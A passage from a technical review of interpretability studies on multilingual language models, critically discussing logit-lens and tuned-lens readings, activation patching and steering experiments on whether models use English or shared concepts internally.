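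The correction shows that the model can use the Arabic information but made little use of it without the correction. The prompt may have caused part of the original failure, because it required the English words TRUE and FALSE as answers in every language.

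## Decoding intermediate layers into words

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state, skipping the layers in between, so it needs no training, unlike a probe, which learns its direction from labelled examples. When researchers tried this on models answering in French or Chinese, they often found English words in the middle layers, and the idea spread that such models "think in English". Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this a widespread assumption and question it in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*.

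### A French word on its way to Chinese

The claim originated in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). They studied Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" and 雪 (snow), and then "fleur" followed by an opening quotation mark. The correct next token is 花 (flower).

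To see what the model favours after layer *j*, one takes the vector $h_n^{(j)}$ at the last position, applies the normalisation that usually follows the final layer, multiplies by the output matrix $U$ (one row per token) and applies softmax. One then adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right answer in language $\ell$:

$$p^{(j)} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_n^{(j)})\right), \qquad P_j(\ell) = \sum_{t \in S_\ell} p^{(j)}_t .$$

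For English, the set $S_\ell$ contains "flower" and prefixes such as "flow" and "fl". For Chinese, it contains 花 and the first of the character's three bytes. Later studies also include synonyms. The English and Chinese probabilities need not add up to 1, because most tokens belong to neither set.

In Llama 2 7B, the intermediate layers rank "flower" first and the last layer ranks 花 first. The 70B model, which has 80 layers, goes through three phases when it translates into Chinese:

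| Layers | Language of the likeliest answer | Entropy | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | None | About 14 bits | About 20% |
| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese | Low | Rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. In the first half of the model it is close to its maximum, about 15 bits for 32,000 tokens, so the lens reveals almost nothing there. Wendler and colleagues saw English appear first in all three model sizes, for German, French and Russian as well as Chinese, and also when the model repeated a word or filled a gap in a sentence. The exception was repeating Chinese words, where the probability of Chinese rose as early as that of English. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, behaved like Llama 2.

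### Why an English reading need not mean an English state

Token energy is the reason that Wendler and colleagues do not simply conclude that Llama 2 translates into English first. It measures how far a state points in directions that the output layer reads:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(u_t, h)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)},$$

where $u_t$ is the row of $U$ for token $t$ and $v$ is the number of tokens. A typical token's own row has an energy of about 100%, compared with 20% for the middle layers. Much of the state therefore has little effect on the lens, although later layers may use it, for example to determine which language to answer in. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

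A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a state has one coordinate for the concept, one for the language of the next word, and one for context, and the vocabulary has four words. (Normalisation is left out.)

| Word | Concept | Language | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| tree | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 花 (flower) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 树 (tree) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the middle-layer state is (4, 0, 10). Its language coordinate of zero favours neither language, but the English words have larger concept values, so "flower" scores 8, 花 scores 4, and the lens gives "flower" a probability of 98%. The context value of 10 represents an instruction to answer in Chinese and doesn't affect these scores. If a later layer uses it to raise the language coordinate to 4, the score for "flower" falls to 4, the score for 花 rises to 12, and the model answers in Chinese.

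A state of (4, −2, 10), which does lean towards English, would also decode as "flower". The lens can't distinguish a model that first chooses an English word from one that holds a concept whose nearest word happens to be English.

### Models with other training data

If English appears because it dominated training, the intermediate layers of a model trained on other data should decode into another language. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared three 13B models, Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp, on 166 words. Swallow is Llama 2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

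When the answer was Japanese, the lens decoded Llama 2's intermediate layers into English and Swallow's into both English and Japanese, while LLM-jp's showed almost no English on the repetition and gap-filling tasks. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese when the answer was Chinese, and English when it was French. The languages the lens finds therefore depend on both the training data and the output language. These results are equally compatible with a concept space biased towards whichever languages dominated training.

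Zhong and colleagues also asked Llama 2, in Japanese, when the school year starts in Japan. Its middle layers favoured "nine", for September, and "four", for April, appeared only in later layers. The researchers attributed this to the influence of American culture through English. They may be right, but schools in many countries start in September, so the model could have begun with the most common answer, regardless of which language its middle layers use.

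Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, ran 54 translation tasks in 13 languages on Aya-23-8B, which was trained on a balanced mix of 23 languages. During translation from English to Chinese, its layers 20 to 27 also assigned probability to other languages, including Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B favoured English until the last layers, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, an adaptation of Llama 2, favoured Chinese in most layers. English still had the highest probability in Aya.

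These studies used prompts with one correct word, but Schut and colleagues let four larger models write freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Each model produced 720 sentences. GPT-4o judged whether an exact English translation or close synonym of each word had appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, one had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B.

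Nouns and verbs appeared in English most often. As Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English counterpart of "du" or "le". A model that wrote an English sentence internally and then translated it would presumably need the small words too, so this result fits an English-biased concept space better than literal translation. The percentages would be easier to interpret with a null baseline, because GPT-4o picked the best match from a list of decoded words, and some lists may contain a near-synonym by chance. One such baseline is how often GPT-4o still finds a match when given the list from a different sentence.

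Model size may also matter. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) compared the lens probabilities of multiple-choice answers in the prompt's language with those of their English translations. Small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models favoured English in the middle layers, but Gemma 2 27B favoured the prompt's language from layer 22 onwards. Schut and colleagues, however, found that the same size of Gemma looked the most English. The task may explain the conflict. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the answers in its own language, so a state that prepares to copy one of them would look less English. Larger models may be better at this copying.

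*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It reports that their internal predictions develop in much the same way in every language and broadly align with English.

### How the vocabulary affects the reading

The lens can only decode a state into tokens in the model's vocabulary, and English has more whole-word tokens than most languages. In Wendler and colleagues' repetition task, all the English words were single tokens, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones were. If a Russian word has no token of its own, the output matrix has no row for it, so the closest match to a state that holds the concept may be an English token. Wendler and colleagues noticed that the detour through English was weaker for words that had their own tokens.

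Word splitting can't be the whole explanation. Mixtral splits all 64 Mandarin words that Schut and colleagues counted, while Gemma keeps 50 of them whole, yet the two models had almost the same rate of English matches. Aya keeps 47 whole, about as many as Gemma, but had a much lower rate.

Zhong and colleagues handle words split into several pieces by feeding in the pieces one at a time and multiplying their probabilities. This penalises long words, since four pieces at 0.8 each give only 0.41. Lim and colleagues correct for length, which can overcompensate because the last pieces of a word are often nearly certain given the first ones.

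Rare characters cause a different problem. When a tokenizer has no token for a character, it splits it into bytes, and 花 shares its first byte with 4,095 other characters. Hindi, Tamil and Thai letters all begin with the same byte, so a lens that counts first bytes cannot distinguish these languages.

Schut and colleagues list 14 Dutch words that are the same in English and so count for both languages. They list no German ones, even though their German words include "Bank" and "Bus", which differ from the English only in the capital letter. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so Zhong and colleagues chose word pairs that are written differently in the two languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which studies Japanese, avoids this problem by reporting tokens only as English or non-English.

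Latin-script tokens in intermediate layers can also be romanised words from other languages. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) studied Hindi, four other Indian languages, Chinese and Georgian, in models including Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B. When Llama 2 7B translated "porte" (door) into Hindi, layers 20 to 29 intermittently showed fragments of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, before the Hindi script appeared. A study that counted every Latin-script token as English would have misclassified these fragments. However, when the model is partway through writing a word, Saji and colleagues count any substring of its romanised form as a match if the substring's probability exceeds 0.1. A single letter can match by chance, so the romanised form of an unrelated word would be a useful control.

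Qian and Scherrer separate script from language by counting function words that exist only in English. In translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, Latin-script tokens already had about half the probability in the first 15 layers, so the baseline for Latin script is 0.5. The probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. This is clearer evidence of English than the script alone, but some of the rise could come from the source sentence, which was also in English.

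### Steering and causal tests

Interventions can test whether later layers use the information that the lens decodes. Schut and colleagues steered their models with two vectors. The first represented a topic, such as animals, and was the difference between the model's representations of sentences about that topic and of contrasting sentences. The second pushed the output towards a chosen language. They counted steering as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and did not degenerate into repetition. Topic vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those computed from sentences in the output language.

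This is good evidence that the model uses the same direction across languages, and it answers the objection that the English-like part of the state might not affect the output. But it does not show that the direction is specifically English. In the four-word example, the difference between English sentences about flowers and English sentences about trees would lie along the concept coordinate, so adding it would change a Chinese answer too.

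Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should work equally well if the concept space is universal. This holds only if the vectors are estimated equally well. Their dataset has ten sentences per word in each language, and a model trained mostly on English may represent the English sentences with less noise. Topic vectors from different languages already pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If the French vectors worked as well as the English ones when computed from more sentences, noise would be a better explanation for the gap than the lack of a universal concept space.

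Lim and colleagues found that steering hidden states towards English improved the smaller models' answers, while steering them away made the answers considerably worse. The improvement is more informative than the decline, because pushing a model in almost any unusual direction can make its answers worse.

Schut and colleagues also used causal tracing to locate facts. They added noise to the country's name in "The capital of Canada is", then restored one clean hidden state at a time and measured how far the probability of "Ottawa" recovered. The states that aided this recovery were in similar layers in every language. But a model could store separate English and French copies of a fact in the same layer, so this does not establish a shared representation.

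A stronger test mixed the hidden states for the same question in two languages, such as English and Dutch:

$$\alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}} .$$

Accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, as expected if each state is the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language. The models answered most often in English, which Schut and colleagues take as further evidence of an English-centred space, but this preference could also come entirely from the language part. The language of some answers is also hard to determine, because many capitals, including Ottawa, have the same name in English and Dutch.

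### The tuned lens

A hidden state from the middle of a model may be arranged differently from the final state that the output layer expects, so the logit lens can return nonsense even when the state is informative. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, fits a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $M_j$ and a shift $b_j$:

$$\tilde p^{(j)} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(U\,\operatorname{norm}(M_j h^{(j)} + b_j)\right).$$

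Training adjusts $M_j$ and $b_j$ to bring $\tilde p^{(j)}$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The tuned lens's correction may make changes that the model makes only in later layers. In the four-word example, a matrix that adds 0.4 times the context coordinate to the language coordinate turns (4, 0, 10) into (4, 4, 10). The tuned lens then outputs 花 with near certainty, although the model has not yet moved towards Chinese. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason, as did Saji and colleagues. The two lenses disagree in practice. When Bayazit and colleagues generated short continuations from the later layers, the logit lens gave more probability to English, while the tuned lens gave more to the languages of the task.

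The text used for fitting also matters. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted a related tool, the Jacobian lens, which averages how small changes in a hidden state affect the model's later computation. On Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese texts gave different top tokens for 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10%. On 39 of 80 prompts for a Qwen model, the English lens returned Latin script and the Chinese lens returned Chinese characters for the same hidden state. The language of a lens's output can therefore come from the text used to fit it rather than from the model's hidden state.

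Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-TunedLens*, treat the choice of fitting language as important. They fitted a tuned lens for Sarvam-1, an Indian model, on text in ten Indian languages and English, and tested it on translated exam questions. They measured how often the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction. In the first 15 layers, the logit lens scored below 0.02 for most Indian languages. The tuned lens scored 0.11 for Telugu and 0.10 for Gujarati at layer 1, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for Indian languages in layers 5 to 20.

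The measure tests exactly what the tuned lens was trained to do, so it was bound to favour that lens. This weakens their reading of the early scores as a sign that the lens decodes meaning from the first layers. The drop after layer 1 also suggests a simpler explanation. A vector so early in the model depends heavily on the current token, and a fitted map can learn which token usually comes next. A table of common token pairs might score about as well, and would make a good baseline. The case for fitting on Indian languages instead of English is weaker still, since the main example of the ordinary tuned lens failing is a single Hindi question.

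### Checks on a lens result

- *Separate word sets.* Remove every token that could begin the answer in two of the languages, including single letters and bytes, and repeat the count with a wrong concept to see how much probability it gets by chance.
- *Equal token counts.* Compare "flower" with 花 when both are single tokens, and report split words separately.
- *A model trained mainly on another language.* Ideally it has the same tokenizer. Chinese-LLaMA-2 has about 20,000 more tokens than Llama 2, so its Chinese readings could come from the new vocabulary as well as the new training text.
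- *A second fitting language*, for any lens that needs fitting.
- *Agreement with an intervention on the same prompts.* Qian and Scherrer did this with activation patching, and both methods showed an English-leaning default emerging at around layer 16 and the scripts of other output languages only from layer 24.

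## Swapping activations between prompts in different languages

Much of the work comparing languages with activation patching builds on an experiment in which Dumas and colleagues prompted a model to translate single words.

### Copying one vector between prompts

Each prompt gives five words with their translations and then a sixth word without one. The donor prompt translates from German to Italian and ends with "Buch" (book), the label "Italiano" and an opening quotation mark. The recipient prompt translates from French to Chinese and ends in the same way, but with the French word "citron" (lemon). The procedure has four steps:

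1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the vector at the last token, the quotation mark, after layer $j$.
2. Run the model on the recipient prompt up to layer $j$, and overwrite the vector at its last token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the probabilities of the next token.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

With $D$ for the donor prompt and $R$ for the recipient prompt, the intervention is

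$$h_{\text{last}}^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow h_{\text{last}}^{(j)}(D).$$

The prompts differ in both concept and output language, so the answer reveals which of the two came from the donor:

| | In Italian (donor) | In Chinese (recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Book (donor) | libro | 书 |
| Lemon (recipient) | limone | 柠檬 |

In Llama 2 7B, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, the likeliest answer depended on the layer:

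| Layer patched | Likeliest answer | What the patch changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Nothing |
| About 12–16 | limone | The language |
| From about 16 | libro | The language and the concept |

"Limone" is the most informative answer because neither prompt would produce it alone. After the patch, the later layers can still use every other position in the recipient prompt. If the copied vector specifies Italian but no concept, they can take the concept from "citron", and the model answers "limone". From about layer 16, the copied vector already contains the concept of a book. The output language therefore reaches the last token before the concept does. "Libro" is less surprising in the deepest layers, since a patch after the final layer copies the donor's output.

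To find out what the quotation mark's vector contains in layers 0 to 11, Dumas and colleagues used donor prompts that paired random words in random languages. The model could not infer an output language from these prompts, yet copying the vector in these layers did not lower the probability of the right answer. In these layers, the vector seems to indicate only that an answer comes next. When the donor prompt had no examples, the probability began to fall at layer 4. Replacing the quotation marks with @ signs lowered the probability in the earliest layers but made little difference in layers 5 to 11, so by layer 5 the model seems to represent both symbols as the same kind of marker.

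The "limone" stage was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. These models may determine the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

### Moving the concept without the language

The patches at the last token never made 书 the most likely answer, because the vector there contains the output language before it contains the concept. Dumas and colleagues therefore copied the vector at the last token of "Buch" to the last token of "citron". They did this at layer $j$ and every later layer, because the concept reaches the final quotation mark over several layers. For every $j$ from 0 to 15, the model gave 书 a high probability.

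Two of the hypotheses from the first section predict this result. The model may represent "Buch" as a concept independent of language, or as "book in German", with meaning and language entangled, and translate it into Chinese through a separate German-to-Chinese mechanism.

Dumas and colleagues tried to separate the hypotheses by averaging the vectors of the same concept from five donor prompts:

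$$\bar h^{(a)} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h^{(a)}(D_i) \qquad \text{for every layer } a \ge j.$$

The words to be translated were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If each vector is the sum of a shared concept $z_C$ and a language part, the average still contains the whole of $z_C$:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_i (z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_i z_{\ell_i}.$$

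With the average, the probability of 书 stayed high and exceeded its level with the single German donor. They had expected the average to be an incoherent mixture that the model could not translate if the concepts were entangled. Averaging also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

They also put averaged vectors into prompts that ask for a definition. Llama 2 7B then defined the donor concept, and a sentence-similarity model scored these definitions as at least as close to reference definitions as those from ordinary prompts. The model can therefore use the averages to write whole sentences as well as to choose one token.

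### Does averaging exclude separate representations?

An average can also work in a model with no shared concepts. Suppose a model has one coordinate for each of the five input languages. Each coordinate is 1 for that language's word for "book", −1 for its word for "lemon", and 0 for words in other languages. "Buch" is then (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the Russian word for "book" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Five separate mechanisms each add one coordinate to the score for 书.

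The German donor alone gives 书 a score of 1. The average of the five donors is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the five mechanisms together still give a score of 1. If the model first rescales the vector to length 1, much as normalisation does in a real model, each coordinate becomes 0.45 and the score rises to 2.24. Averaging would then improve the translation even though the model represents the concept separately in each language.

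This works because the mechanisms respond to weak inputs and their outputs add up. If each mechanism did not respond to values below 0.5, the average would produce no output, as Dumas and colleagues expected. Their experiment is therefore evidence only against entangled representations that fail when averaging weakens them.

As a control, they also averaged over five different sets of example words, all translated from German to Italian. This did not raise the probability of 书, so the gain does not come simply from cancelling out the influence of the examples. But this control can't distinguish between the two hypotheses either. In the made-up model, all five vectors for "Buch" would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so their average would be the same and the score would stay at 1.

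Dumas and colleagues explain the gain across languages as a kind of majority vote, because the model may map the word to the right concept in some languages but not in others. A majority vote also works if the languages have separate representations. If the made-up model wrongly took the Russian word to mean "lemon", the score before rescaling would still be 0.6 in favour of 书.

One of the five input languages is Chinese, which is also the language of the answer. The average therefore includes the vector for the Chinese word itself, and the model could partly be copying that word. Leaving the recipient prompt's languages out of the average would remove this possibility.

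A more direct test of the hypotheses would be to find the direction that separates "book" from "lemon" in German prompts, erase it from the vector at "citron", and check whether the French-to-Chinese translation gets worse. It should get worse if the concept is shared, but not in the made-up model. Until someone does this, the shared concept remains the simpler explanation, mainly because the alternative needs a working mechanism for every pair of languages.

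### What reaches the last token first

The order in which information appears in the last token's vector seems to depend on the task. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" in two multilingual decoders, XGLM and EuroLLM. They copied the last token's vector from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. The vector first contained the relation ("capital of") and only later the output language. They describe this result as the opposite of the one for translation.

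Fierro and colleagues interpret the last token's vector as an instruction that the later layers apply to something else in the prompt, which makes the two results easier to reconcile. In the translation task, the model applies the instruction "translate into Italian" to "citron". In the factual task, it applies "name the country, in English" to "Paris". The "concept" that arrives late in translation therefore corresponds to Paris, not to the relation. In both tasks, the instruction appears first and the result of applying it appears later.

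*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) splits the instruction further. Its recipient prompt translates "I saw the green car" into French, where the noun comes before the adjective, and its donor prompt translates "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first. Both prompts stop just before the noun phrase's first content word. Without a patch, Llama 3 8B continues with "voiture" (car). With a patch, the likeliest word changes in three steps:

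| Patch from layer | Likeliest word | What comes from the donor |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | verte (green, French) | Word order |
| 17 | groene (green, Dutch) | Word order and language |
| 19 | rode (red, Dutch) | Word order, language and content |

The study reports this sequence in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, but the effect of word order alone is small. At the best layer, patching raised the average probability of the word that differed only in word order by 0.05 to 0.10 in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse. In mGPT, the increase rounded to zero on two of the three datasets, so those results are hardly evidence for the sequence. The late appearance of content is also partly guaranteed, because patching the deepest layers copies the whole answer.

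### Concept patching during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging experiment on 26 checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) of EuroLLM-1.7B. They used 256 pairs of concepts, all nouns, with human translations. For each recipient prompt they compared three kinds of donor:

- *Many languages.* The average over all pairs of the languages in the model's training data, leaving out English and both languages of the recipient prompt. For a French-to-English recipient, this means 42 language pairs.
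- *English copying.* One prompt in which the model repeats an English word.
- *Same pair.* One prompt with the recipient's own input and output languages.

Leaving the recipient's languages out of the donors fixes the problem with the Chinese donor word, unless the output is Chinese. In that case the fix is only partial, because the donors still include Cantonese, which shares many written words with Chinese. Körner and colleagues also let the model generate several tokens and checked the whole word.

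For most language pairs, patching in activations averaged over many languages gave accuracy at least as high as ordinary translation of the same concept throughout training. The researchers conclude that a shared concept space arises early. The comparison is weak evidence about the first checkpoints, whose outputs were often gibberish, but patching remained about as accurate as ordinary translation as both improved. When the output was English, activations from English copying prompts worked best early in training. For Chinese and Russian outputs, the average over many languages worked as well or better, which is hard to explain if the model must first go through an English-specific representation.

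The same-pair donor did no better than ordinary translation, and did worse for some languages with less training text. This donor involves no change of language, so any loss must come from the patching itself. Körner and colleagues suggest that the patch does not fully overwrite the recipient's information.

A same-pair donor is therefore a fairer standard for functional interchangeability than an unpatched run. Vectors from other languages meet this standard if they work as well as vectors from the same pair. Here they generally did, but the comparison was between an average of 42 vectors and a single vector. Averaging vectors from 42 same-pair prompts would make it fair.

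#### How good the shared concepts are

Patching improved accuracy over ordinary translation most when the output language was English, followed by Chinese and then Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. Patching was less accurate for rare words than for common ones, and for French and Spanish inputs, it produced more errors on the rarest concepts than ordinary translation did.

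Native speakers classified all of the English and Chinese outputs after patching, and the Russian outputs for 111 concepts. The model was more often partly right than completely wrong. It might produce "drink" for "liquor", "dress" for "skirt", or the right noun in the wrong grammatical form. Its terms were more often too general than too specific. The averaged vectors therefore seem to convey roughly the right meaning, but not always the exact word.

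Some of the apparent gains did not reflect better translation. The French word "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado". The model sometimes translated it as "avocado" when the expected answer was "attorney", but it answered "attorney" after patching with vectors from other languages. Likewise, it copied French "tour" unchanged into English, but produced "tower" after patching.

In these cases, the patched model gets the concept from the Finnish, Polish and other words instead of the ambiguous French word, and most of those words don't share the ambiguity. A gain over the unpatched run may therefore only mean that the donor words were clearer. This could also explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found when they replaced a single German donor with five languages.

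Accuracy also improved in the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, when its developers added text translated directly between many languages. Körner and colleagues think this text improved the alignment. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34% then, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The comparison of English–Finnish models described earlier found little lasting benefit from parallel text.

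Two larger models gave broadly similar results. In Apertus 8B, the average over many languages worked at the first available checkpoint, but that checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, too late to show how the ability developed. In OLMo-2 7B, trained mainly on English text, the average also worked and improved during training, though it generally worked less well than English copying.

### When a successful patch carries no content

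In the experiments described so far, the donor and recipient prompts had different concepts, so the answer showed whether a concept had moved. Many studies instead use the same content in two languages and count a patch as successful if the answer improves. The improvement could then come from the donor's content or from something that any donor in the same language would supply, such as an instruction to answer in English.

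Qian and Scherrer designed an experiment to separate these. They took a FLORES+ sentence that gemma-3-4b-pt, a 34-layer model, translated well in one direction and badly in another. For example, it might translate the Russian version into English well and the Ukrainian version into Chinese badly. They used the good direction as the donor and the bad one as the recipient. They patched only the vector at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, and only while the model generated the first token of its translation.

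Let $d_i$ be the donor vector for sentence $i$ at some layer, $r_i$ the recipient vector, and $\bar d$ and $\bar r$ their averages over all sentences. They compared four patches:

| Donor | New vector in the recipient run | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | $d_i$ | This sentence's content, and whatever all donor prompts have in common |
| Shuffled | $d_{\pi(i)}$, from another sentence | The wrong content, and whatever all donor prompts have in common |
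| Mean | $\gamma\,\bar d$ | Only what the donor prompts have in common |
| Mean difference | $r_i + (\bar d - \bar r)$ | The typical difference between the two directions, added to the recipient's own vector |

The factor $\gamma$ scales the mean donor to the length of a typical single vector. Without it, the mean donor could fail simply because it is too short.

#### Layer 16: a switch to English

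For the six pairs of directions in which the donor translated into English and the recipient did not, Qian and Scherrer compared the output with the English reference translation. They used chrF++, which measures the overlap in characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. The average gains over the unpatched run, for 980 cases, were:

| Layer | Matched | Shuffled | Mean | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
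| 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 31.8 | 29.4 |

The patch at layer 16 made the model translate the recipient prompt's own sentence into English. A donor from an unrelated sentence had the same effect as the matched donor, and adding a constant vector worked as well, so the patch switched the output to English in the same way for every sentence. A researcher who had tried only the matched donor might have taken the 28.5 points as evidence that the model transferred the sentence's meaning at that layer.

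#### Layer 17: content

One layer later, the matched donor gained 36.1 points and the shuffled donor gained 31.8, so about 4 points of the gain depend on having the right sentence.

The effect of content is easier to isolate when both prompts translate into the same language, because then a patch can't help by switching the output language. In seven such pairs of directions, the matched donor at layer 17 raised chrF++ by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35 and the mean donor by 0.34. The matched and shuffled donors already differed slightly, by 0.43 points, at layer 16, so content may begin to arrive slightly before the language switch is complete.

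This gap shows that the patch transferred something specific to the sentence, but not that it transferred the whole sentence's meaning. The last token's vector also determines the first word of the translation, which can affect everything after it. If forcing the unpatched model to begin with the donor's first word gave the same gain, the patch would have transferred little more than that word.

The gap between matched and shuffled donors looks much larger on the Belebele reading questions. At layer 17, accuracy in the failing language reached 0.71 with the matched donor and 0.26, about chance, with the shuffled one. The patched model gave the same answer as the matched donor in 80% of cases, up from 30% at layer 16.

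The matched donor may have transferred only the letter of the correct option. The shuffled donor can't rule this out, because a letter taken from a different question would be correct about a quarter of the time and so score close to 0.25. Qian and Scherrer did not include the control that Ravisankar and colleagues used, an unrelated question with the same correct letter. Their result is therefore strong evidence that the answer transfers between languages, but weaker evidence that an understanding of the passage does.

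#### Layer 24: other output languages

When the donor translated into a language other than English, the output usually switched later, at layers 22 to 24. It switched more often when the two output languages were more different. The patch changed Khmer to Chinese in 44% of cases, but Nynorsk to Swedish in 12% and Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model starts with an English default, then settles the content, and then the specific output language. Their logit-lens readings agree with the timing of the language stages.

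This seems to conflict with the translation experiment on Llama 2, in which swapping activations transferred the output language, Italian, at earlier layers than the concept. But German and English also switched early in gemma-3-4b-pt, and Italian resembles them in having a Latin script and plenty of training text. The language may therefore transfer before the concept only for languages like these. Repeating the Llama 2 experiment with a donor prompt for translation into Chinese would test this.

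The model may represent the difference between closely related languages, such as Nynorsk and Swedish, despite their low rates. The recipient prompt still contains its language label and five translations in the original output language, and later layers can attend to those positions and undo the patch's effect.

#### Sparse features and other models

Qian and Scherrer also tried to produce the language switches with a few features from sparse autoencoders. At the layers where swapping in the whole donor vector switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English, the selected features had almost no effect on the output language. At layers 24 and 25, a few features easily described the difference between related languages, but adding or removing them did not change the output language either. Describing a difference with a few features therefore does not guarantee that editing those features at the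 same position will change the output language.

The sequence of stages also appeared in two other models:

| | gemma-3-4b-pt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English (layer) | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content (layer) | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Related output languages (layer) | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled, at the switch | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled, one layer later | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

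In Llama the separation is less clean. The switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor has a small but statistically significant advantage at layer 13. That advantage is only 1.6% of the total effect at that layer, compared with 13% at layer 14. The sparse-feature results are hard to compare across models because the autoencoders for Qwen and Llama reconstructed the models' vectors much less accurately than those for Gemma.

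### Other ways a patch can mislead

A patch tests only the token position it changes. In Llama 2, the last token depends on the word's position for the concept only until about layer 15. Patching the word at layer 20 would therefore have little effect, even though the model still represents the concept at the last token. A failed patch at one position is weak evidence that the model lacks the information or does not use it.

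If the recipient's word has several tokens and the researcher replaces only the last one's vector, later layers can still use the others. This may partly explain why same-pair donors sometimes do worse than ordinary translation. Replacing all the vectors is not simple, because the donor's word may have a different number of tokens. The safest check is to repeat the experiment on words that are single tokens in both languages.

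Many studies measure only the probability of the answer's first token, which can credit the model with the wrong word. Körner and colleagues point out that "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. Dumas and colleagues avoid some of these errors by excluding pairs of concepts whose possible answers share a first token. Checking the whole word is safer, but it requires a list of acceptable answers, which can omit correct synonyms or include wrong words. When Körner and colleagues tried to add synonyms from BabelNet, the ones for "acid" included many street names for LSD.

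A patched run combines vectors that the model would not normally produce together, so its output may be an artifact of this unusual combination. Averaging adds another problem, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. The average of five equally long vectors at right angles to one another is less than half as long as each of them. Rescaling the average restores its length, but its direction may still be one that never occurs in an ordinary run.

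Some parts of a model, called backup components, become active only when another part fails. They can keep the output unchanged after a patch, even though the model normally uses the patched vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions this as a source of false negatives.

*Choice of metric.* The same change in a token's score before softmax can change its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the score raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.07. Fierro and colleagues found that probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens in EuroLLM, and relied mainly on the scores.

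Measures of translation quality can disagree too. From layer 20 onwards in gemma-3-4b-pt, the mean donor scored higher than the matched donor on chrF++, by 4.8 points at layer 32. On xCOMET-XL, a learned measure of translation quality, the matched donor scored slightly higher at layer 20, and the two were level at layer 32. Qian and Scherrer therefore think the donors differ in their effect on wording rather than meaning.

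#### Patching only part of a vector

Researchers sometimes patch a single direction instead of a whole vector, for example to find one that represents a concept independently of language. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched vector is

$$h' = h_R + (v\cdot h_D - v\cdot h_R)\,v,$$

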